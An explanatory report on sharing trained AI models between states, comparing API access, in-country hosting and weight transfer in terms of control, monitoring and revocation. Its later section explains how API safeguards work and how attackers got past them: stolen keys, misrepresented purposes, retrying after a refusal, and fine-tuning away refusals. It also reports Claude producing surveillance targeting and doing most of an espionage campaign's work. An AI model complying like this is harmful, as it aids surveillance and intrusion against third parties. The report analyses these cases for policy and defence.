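# Sharing Trained AI Models Between States: Weight Transfer, API Access and the Trade-offs in Control, Verification and Security

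## What exactly is shared when a state shares a trained model?

International sharing of AI models means that people and governments in one country use a model that a company in another country has trained. It is common because very few countries make the leading models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts two, the United States and China, which together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems. All other countries depend to some degree on access from abroad. The developer is the company that trained the model, the provider state is the state with legal authority over the developer, and the recipient state is the state that gets access. The provider state does not usually possess the model, so it acts by permitting, ordering or forbidding what the developer does with it.

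A developer can share a model by opening a website to foreign users or by sending them the complete file. People call both "access", but the two methods leave the sharing and receiving states in very different positions.

### Weights, inference and safeguards

The models at issue are neural networks, which are very large webs of connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight. In training, the developer feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The developer ends up with a file containing the final weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the first and most compute-intensive stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds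 of thousands of specialised chips.

Inference means running the trained model, which uses its weights to compute an answer to a request. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do this. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who has both, often through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another and gets results back.

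Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen material. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images so that it reads scans better. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model decline dangerous requests, but someone else can undo this with further fine-tuning.

Measures against harmful use are called safeguards. Some are in the weights themselves, such as the trained habit of declining requests. Others are in the software around the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, user accounts, logs and limits on volume. Bengio and colleagues distinguish in the same way between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A recipient who gets only the weights gets the model without the surrounding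 filters and logs, and can choose whether to rebuild them.

### An expensive original and a cheap copy

Training costs have risen fast. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 and GPT-3 a year later at $4 to 5 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

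Even a figure of that size can understate what it took to develop a model if it covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took about 23% (MiniMax) and 12% (Z.ai) of the research computing budget. Three companies are a small sample and the error margins are wide, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three. A state that receives finished weights benefits from all those experiments, including the failed ones, without paying for them.

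Computing is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that hardware made up 47–67% of development cost, staff 29–49% and energy the small remainder. Spending has grown considerably since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes serving customers as well as training.

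Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 for open release, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or roughly that many weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, about what an ordinary external hard disk holds. The developer keeps its own copy, so it loses only exclusivity in a transfer.

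Running the copy requires holding the weights in the memory of fast chips, so a ministry that has the file but no such chips can do little with it. Some designs reduce the arithmetic (*The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes one that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step), but the machine must still store all the parameters. Training is a large expense incurred once per model generation, while inference costs money with every use. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that API users pay the developer for inference through fees, whereas users who download a model may get the file for free but have to find the computing power themselves.

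### Where the idea of structured access comes from

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave a name to the idea that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. The paper treats a model as both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can allow certain uses of the tool while keeping the information private. The main example at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access only through a web page and an API.

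Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a model does not work for a technology with both good and bad uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. Whoever shares information also cannot take it back later or stop the recipient from passing it on.

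In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. She drew on systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. Later schemes build on this work. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit both Shevlane and Solaiman but argue that regulators, rather than developers, should decide who gets which level of access.

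Shevlane considered the criticism that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Part of the reply was that handing out copies gives each user the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. Sharing that power, Shevlane argued, requires putting the developer's decisions under wider governance, such as government regulation. This seems right within one country, but it is less reassuring between countries because no regulator has authority over both. A recipient state that accepts structured access accepts rules set by a foreign company and, behind the company, a foreign government.

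### Six forms of access

Dennis and colleagues applied the idea to relations between states and described three routes: applications, APIs and openly published weights. Governments also have intermediate options, which bring the total to six forms, ordered from the one where the developer hands over least to the one where it hands over everything. Suppose a health ministry wants a foreign model to extract diagnoses and prescriptions from doctors' notes in patient records and flag dangerous combinations of drugs.

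The ministry buys a **finished application**, and staff type or upload records into it. They can do only what the product allows. In a similar real case, Sheba Medical Center, an Israeli hospital, agreed to use ChatGPT for Healthcare across its clinical, research and operational teams (Pennic, 2026, *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI in First International ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

**API access.** The ministry writes its own software to send records to the model in bulk and store the answers in the ministry's database. The ministry decides how to word the requests and can remove names from the records before sending them. The model still runs on machines belonging to the developer or its cloud partner, and the ministry receives only its outputs.

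**An API that allows fine-tuning** lets the ministry also upload a few thousand annotated records in its own language, which the developer's machines use to train an adapted version. The ministry can use that version but cannot download it. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists fine-tuning as available for the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as for the downloadable Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3. Fine-tuning gives the user some power over safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, though a developer who controls the API can notice such an attempt and withdraw the adapted version.

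**In-country hosting.** The model runs in a data centre inside the recipient state, while the developer keeps some technical lock on the weights. Shevlane described early versions, such as expiring licences and encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, and judged control of software on someone else's computer "an uphill struggle". A newer approach, confidential computing, uses hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read them. In-country hosting appeals to the ministry because patient records stay in the country. These arrangements vary more than those under any other heading, since the developer's own staff may run the service, or the ministry may run a sealed machine that the developer cannot see into.

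In a weight transfer, the developer gives the ministry a usable copy of the model under agreed terms. The ministry can run it with no outside connection and fine-tune it on every record it has. The ministry also largely controls whether the copy spreads further. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case, and a week later they leaked onto a public file-sharing network, according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). The leak shows that one careless or disloyal recipient is enough to make a model public. It is weak evidence of how often transfers between states would leak, because one ministry with guarded premises is a safer holder than a scattered group of researchers.

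**Open-weight release.** The developer publishes the weights and the ministry downloads them, but any other ministry, company or criminal group can download them too. Developers often keep the training data and code private, so "open-weight" does not mean "open-source". Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that these licences constrain users much, and cite reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models in breach of the licence terms. If the ministry lacks chips, it can pay another company to run the model, but that company then handles the ministry's records.

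| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off | Where the patient records go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | Developer | Developer, and any cloud partner | Developer | Developer | Into a foreign product, usually abroad |
| API access | Developer | Developer, and any cloud partner | Developer | Developer | Usually abroad, without names if the ministry removes them |
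| API with fine-tuning | Developer, including the adapted version | Developer, and any cloud partner; also the training examples | Developer; ministry within set limits | Developer | Usually abroad, both as training examples and as daily requests |
| In-country hosting | A locked copy sits in the recipient state; developer controls the lock | Ministry; developer too if it runs the service | Developer; ministry only as far as the lock allows | Developer, by withholding keys; recipient state, by closing the site | To a data centre in the country |
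| Weight transfer | Developer and ministry | Ministry | Each, for its own copy | Ministry, for its own copy | To the ministry's own machines |
| Open-weight release | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, for their own copy | Each holder, for its own copy; nobody for all of them | To the ministry's machines, or to a company it hires |

If the developer can switch the model off, the provider state can order the developer to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

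Going down the table, the provider has less control over the model and the ministry's privacy mostly improves, but the ministry also needs more chips and engineers of its own, so the rows are not ranked from worse to better. In-country hosting is an exception because it promises to keep the records in the country while letting the developer shut the model off. Whether it can do both depends on how secure the technical safeguards on the model are.

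### Preventing a use, detecting it, ending access

"Control" over a shared model can mean three things. Suppose the police ask the ministry to use the model to list every patient who has had a certain treatment, and the agreement with the provider forbids this. Control could mean that the model never produces the list, that the developer finds out about it, or that the developer cuts off the ministry's access afterwards.

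Prevention relies on safeguards in and around the model and on choosing who gets access. In Shevlane's example, a developer that did not want its model used for diagnosis could turn away users who wanted it for that purpose, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Prevention works best when a request is plainly harmful. It would probably work badly in the ministry's case, because a record that staff submit to check for drug interactions looks much like one they submit for the police.

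Detection has a better chance there, because someone who sees thousands of requests may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. But the developer, or a party it trusts, must be able to see the requests or some summary of them. The ministry would have to let a foreign company look at what it does with its citizens' medical files, and it may have good legal reasons to refuse.

To end access, or revoke it, the developer only needs to be able to stop the model from running. Revocation prevents the police from using the model to produce another list, but they keep the one they already have. It is also the power recipients have most reason to fear, because a hospital that has rebuilt its routines around the model loses them when the service stops, even if it did nothing wrong.

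A developer can hold one of these powers without the others. Ordinary API access gives it all of them to some degree. If the model ran on a sealed machine in the recipient state with a key that expired every month, the developer could end access without seeing any requests. After a weight transfer, the developer can no longer watch the copy run or stop it, but the model's trained refusals still prevent some uses until someone fine-tunes them away.

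## Why do states share models, and on what terms have they done so?

With every form of access, the provider state gives up some control and the recipient state remains partly dependent. Dennis and colleagues group states' reasons for sharing despite these drawbacks into economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical aims. These motives often call for different forms of access.

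One reason to share models is to promote economic growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity or improve health care and schooling where they live. Without deliberate sharing, the gains may go mainly to rich countries, while automation erodes the cheap-labour advantage that many poorer ones rely on. Price is also a barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A finished application or an API would be sufficient for this purpose, provided it is cheap and remains available.

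Technological self-determination is a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, without undue outside influence. API access does little for self-determination because someone abroad still decides what the model will do. Transferring weights does more, and India's government has made local applications built on open-source models a core part of its IndiaAI programme. Sharing can weaken self-determination if the terms forbid the recipient to develop competing models or require it to use the provider's cloud. Dennis and colleagues cite technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, where restrictive intellectual property clauses kept recipients from adapting green technology to local conditions.

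Provider states have a geopolitical motive for sharing models. They can use access to win support for safety standards, make other states less inclined to race, strengthen defences that protect everyone, or draw countries away from a competitor. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists shared benefits among its three principles and promises poorer countries AI products, services and infrastructure. The United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. The sums have been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy access to American AI.

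Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think that geopolitics outweighs the other motives. They compare sharing to foreign aid used for soft power, and say that fair distribution, though praiseworthy, "barely influences decision-making". The arrangements of 2025 and 2026 mostly support this view, except that companies also wanted customers.

### Five objections to sharing

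Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to sharing models, one of which is that it may be redundant because the market already provides them. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. They reply that heavier use is still expensive. A month of moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. That reply weakens as prices fall, but there is now a better one. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic began to keep its most capable models, the Claude Mythos series, off general sale, so a foreign water utility could not simply buy them. Comparable models may still reach the market, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months.

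Sharing may also be intractable, because it requires governments and companies to act against their own interests. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. About a third of the world's population also lacks the reliable internet that makes a model useful. This objection applies most strongly to large transfers of money or chips. Selling access to a finished model requires much less generosity, because it usually benefits the developer.

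The third worry is that more users will create more chances for misuse, such as developing biological weapons, and that more developers at the frontier might increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing. The provider can choose a safer form of access, such as an API with strict safeguards, or a narrow application for farming or health instead of a general model. This works well where the developer can monitor the users. It also partly addresses the worry about competition, because renting a finished model doesn't give the recipient the chips or staff needed to train one.

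Rivalry between states may leave them little to share. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. They suggest leaving out the capabilities that bear on national security, but doubt that this would be easy or that much of value would remain. Anthropic has since done something similar by selling one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by AI agents. This is one test, run by the developer, but it suggests that a provider can withhold dangerous abilities and still share most of the rest.

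The concern about coercion is harder to answer. A provider state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could wait until a recipient depends on a model, then threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues recommend that recipients help design the arrangements and that there be some means of holding providers to their promises, but they do not show what would make a powerful state accept this.

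API access also makes coercion easier, because the provider state can use the same controls that let a developer stop a dangerous user to cut off a friendly one, as the US did with its directive of June 2026. Each state has to decide whether it is more worried about misuse or about losing access, and providers and recipients will tend to decide differently.

### Access in exchange for commitments

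Some proposals would give states access to the most capable models if they promised to follow safety standards and keep dangerous models from spreading. The usual precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which the United States leads an alliance committed to safe development and to keeping high-risk models from non-members. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines technology transfer and a redistribution of economic gains with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would allow only states with a certified system of AI regulation to import the most advanced chips.

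The bargain addresses a collective action problem. All states may gain from common safety rules, but each has a reason to let the others bear the burden. Access to shared models gives each state a private reward for joining.

What the recipient gives up depends on what it could otherwise have done. A country with no prospect of training a leading model loses little by promising not to train an unsafe one. It mainly has to pass laws, pay inspectors, act against chip smugglers and turn away investors who want to build unregulated data centres. A country with its own serious developer, such as France, gives up more, because the commitments might slow that developer while the country comes to rely on a foreign one. It may also have to let outsiders monitor its data centres.

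The offer can have bad effects. A government that expects to be rewarded for slowing its AI programme has a reason to speed it up first, so that it has more to give up. Dennis and colleagues also cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in whose models of competition sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make a race worth entering.

A state that receives access through an API has a strong reason to keep to the agreed terms, because the developer can end the service as soon as someone detects a breach. After a weight transfer, the provider cannot take the model back, but it can withhold the next one. This is a real penalty while models are improving quickly, because the recipient would be left with an increasingly outdated model.

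The provider has the opposite incentives. It cannot take back weights it has delivered, but it can withdraw API access, and by then the recipient may have closed a national programme that would take years to rebuild. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which planned on promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. Belfield cites a precedent among close allies. Britain and Canada contributed research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

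Governments can make their promises more believable by proceeding in small, reversible steps, ratifying a treaty, putting money in escrow or letting an outside body inspect both sides. These measures deter breaches, but they would stop working if AI gave the provider such a large advantage that it no longer feared retaliation. The bargain therefore looks soundest when the stakes are moderate and both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, and weakest in its most ambitious form, where a state permanently gives up its own frontier programme in return for access.

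### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield also describes how allies could share a model they had paid for together. The United States would lead a public-private partnership with countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The partners would build a very large computing cluster and train models on it. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, so much that even the richest firms would be risking their survival. Besides money, the allies would contribute things the United States needs, including Dutch and Taiwanese chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

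Members could then access the finished model in either of two ways. In the first, users in every member country would send API requests to the partnership's own machines, which Belfield would put in the United States under the protection of US national security agencies. Keeping the weights in one place lowers the risk of theft and misuse.

The second route is to transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. That body would fine-tune the model for particular purposes and offer API access to domestic users. Running the model in several places could also make it faster and more efficient.

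Health ministry staff processing patient records would notice little difference between the two routes, because their software would call an API either way. But with a licensed body, the records could stay in the country, and an organisation subject to the country's own law would decide who may use the model.

Belfield compares the licensed route to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it. Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency similarly check that the licensed bodies do not copy the model or fine-tune it to give it dangerous capabilities. Detecting copying would be harder than the comparison suggests, because copying a model, unlike diverting uranium, leaves no gap in the accounts.

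Belfield prefers to compare the partnership as a whole to the F-35 fighter aircraft programme rather than to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is the more popular precedent for a joint AI project. CERN can include adversaries because its research has little military use. The United States leads the F-35 programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies including Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway share the cost. The three tiers of partners differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether they can bid for subcontracts, and when they get access. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to that of the future cluster, and concedes that the programme is notorious for overruns and delays.

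The F-35 is a reasonable guide to the politics of such a project but a poor guide to the technology. The United States retains influence over delivered jets because an ally cannot duplicate them and needs spare parts and software updates to keep them flying. A licensed body, by contrast, could run its copy of a model for years without help. A jet also serves one branch of government, whereas hospitals, banks and the army might all use a general model at once, so losing it would do far wider damage.

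Belfield expects members other than the United States to have little formal say. Voting could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so the US government would most likely make the decisions, and the others would receive notice or be free to object. Their influence would rest on the threat to leave with their money, machines and engineers. They could in principle start a project without the United States, but Belfield regards this as very much second best, partly because the East Asian members depend on American defence.

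The plan's weak point is feasibility, on which Belfield ranks it below both private and purely national projects. Private companies have continued to train the leading models. Security is another obstacle, especially for the licensed route. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet had security likely to thwart cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders. Sending weights to every member would require many sites to meet a higher standard, protection against hostile states.

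### Project Glasswing and government testers

The closest thing to allied sharing in practice is Project Glasswing, which the company Anthropic runs mainly through API access. Its model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations had access to the model, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar one. Most were American, and according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*, only the US and British governments had access at that stage. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

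On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, health care and communications. It chose organisations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, named Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and eight continental European countries, none of which is a rival of the United States.

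The terms have become more detailed with later models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an organisation that applies to the company's programme for cybersecurity users must give details of itself and the applicant, describe its work and attest to its security controls. By default, users of Mythos 5.2 must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic has announced an alternative in which automated checks run on data stored in the customer's own systems. Customers can also reach Mythos 5 through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which lists an API address for it. In each case the weights stay with the developer and its cloud partners.

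Since August, some users have had a narrower form of access, through finished applications. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a fixed type of result, such as a suggested repair. Users cannot ask the model for an attack. This restriction lets the company serve many more organisations, but they can use the model only for tasks that someone else has chosen.

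ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had to wait for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Glasswing. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the terms were still being negotiated, including how much access the American company would have to EU systems. The US directive followed. When the government lifted it on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* said it was still coordinating with Washington over its other partners at home and abroad. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access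 to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that this was three months after Anthropic had granted access, and that ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

The delay probably had several causes, since the two sides were also haggling over terms. But a recipient now has to satisfy both the developer and the provider state. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes European frustration at Washington's power to choose which allies get the most capable models, and mentions a European defence AI alliance between the companies Helsing and Mistral as a hedge. However, the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that the damage was limited. Allied governments had mixed reactions, but trust was strong between American and European cyber specialists, who had worked together for years.

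Government testing institutes get access on different terms, because they give the developer something useful in return. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, including versions not open to the public, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to break the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve them. The developer can still refuse access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, though the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic was then limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but this does not fully explain the refusal, because Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction when the institute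 tested it.

The European Commission has looked beyond goodwill to its enforcement powers for access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began in August 2026.

Glasswing's published terms require far less than the bargain that the theorists describe. Organisations using the model must guard their access and accept vetting, but their governments do not have to adopt safety standards or give up any AI programme of their own.

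### Country deals and open weights

The United Arab Emirates accepted terms closer to that bargain. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help operate. According to the White House, the UAE committed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, align its national security rules more closely with American ones, and protect American technology from diversion. In return, the UAE mainly gained computing power. An American model that runs on the campus under its developer's control is hosted in-country, but the UAE does not receive its weights.

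American developers have also made agreements directly with governments. In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which offered help with local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's needs. In return, OpenAI wanted partner countries to invest in expanding Stargate, its data-centre project. The form of access varies by country. Estonia arranged for secondary-school pupils to use a finished application, an education version of ChatGPT. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a public-sector service that would be hosted in the country, on a cloud operated by an SAP subsidiary.

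The US government has tried to organise such exports through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and those chosen would receive diplomatic support and help with financing. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The programme leaves the form of access open, so a package could supply its model through an API or from a data centre in the buyer's country.

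Meta's offer of Llama to allied governments was unusual because they could already download the weights. Llama's standard terms forbid military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of the EU and NATO. These governments mainly gained permission, which matters only to a defence ministry that follows licence terms, but they also gained technical help from Meta and its partners.

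China's developers have relied more on open-weight release. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use, and Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026. The Chinese government presents openness as help for developing countries, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The terms are very favourable to recipients, because the developer neither vets them nor retains their data. The companies also have commercial reasons for releasing weights, so it is difficult to say how much of this is diplomacy. Open weights also give China less influence than an API gives the United States, because China can only threaten to withhold future models.

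### Sharing between rivals

Dennis and colleagues can imagine the United States sharing AI with a rival if the United States gained an extremely dominant position. It might then offer limited, conditional access to reassure other powers that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Belfield would keep adversaries out of the allied partnership because of the risk of espionage, and would share information with them instead of the model. For example, the partnership could show them edited risk assessments and test results so that they had less reason to fear a secret project.

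The main American services exclude rival states. As of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Americans can still download open-weight models from Chinese companies, and Chinese users can download them from American ones, but without any agreement between the two governments.

The US-China talks of 2026 produced no reported agreement on access to models. After the September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. Such measures can reduce the danger between rivals without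 either sharing its models.

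## What can the provider see and stop when access is by API?

With API access, as in Project Glasswing, every request reaches a machine that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer has several chances to notice misuse. Suppose the foreign ministry of a recipient state uses an American model to translate and summarise its diplomatic cables, and an official submits a cable about trade talks with the United States for a one-page summary.

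### One request, step by step

The API first checks the key sent with each request, a long password that identifies the account to bill. The developer already has details such as the account owner's name, country and means of payment. This **identity check** turns away people without an account and, in principle, those in countries the developer does not serve. But it cannot show who is using the key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes extortionists who stole a key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

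The next control is a **filter on the request**, usually a classifier, which is a program trained to recognise dangerous material. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Filters work well on narrow topics like this one, but they are bad at judging intentions. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the classifier allowed most of their requests because it targets known weapons and their work might equally have led to medicines. A filter can also stop harmless requests. If the ministry's cable described a nerve-gas attack, the filter might block it because it would share much of its vocabulary with a request for help in carrying one out.

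The **model's own refusals** depend on its training and can be based on the whole conversation, but the results are uneven. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian security units, but it built many of their surveillance tools. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused at first, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

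A **filter on the output** checks the model's answer before it leaves the developer's machines. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but it cannot detect how a harmless-looking answer will be used. For example, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange.

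The trade cable should pass all these checks within seconds. The system also makes a **log** of the request and the answer, which can contain the full text and the classifiers' results. OpenAI keeps such logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it. Logging doesn't stop anything by itself, but it allows **later review**, in which software looks for patterns across many requests and refers suspicious ones to people. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that only become visible this way. Review takes time and covers only what passed through one developer's model. In an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, for example, the user collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups on separate machines and used Claude only to analyse them.

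If the review finds a breach, the developer can suspend the account. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. It received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Reversals were about 3% of appeals in both periods. These figures cover every kind of user and offence, so they are weak evidence of how a government would fare. A narrower Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators had identified them.

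A suspended user may also regain access. The chikungunya request came through a platform that resold access to scientists. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how these steps worked against a capable state. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it.

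The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses in networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on a break-in that needed two to ten minutes of human attention.

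The operators misrepresented the purpose of the work, so neither the filters nor the model's training prevented the campaign from starting. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The developer found a state espionage campaign by monitoring its API, and could warn the targets. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had logs to examine, and discovery would have depended on the victims' defences or ordinary intelligence work.

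However, the monitoring found the campaign only after intrusions had begun. A handful had succeeded, and there were signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Some delay is probably unavoidable when detection relies on a pattern, because the pattern has to form first. Attacks have also become very fast. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ten-day investigation cannot prevent an attack that fast, so the developer would need automatic measures that slow or freeze an account while people look into it.

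Anthropic is the main source for all of this, and it can only describe the campaigns it noticed. Woodward and Rogoyski add that independent analysts thought the group's tools were unsophisticated and that the novelty lay in the coordination and volume. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the method spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including a Russian espionage group that stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

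The same report found no misuse of the stronger Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation. This is some evidence that stricter safeguards and vetting help. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months to try it before the reporting period ended.

### Who is behind the account?

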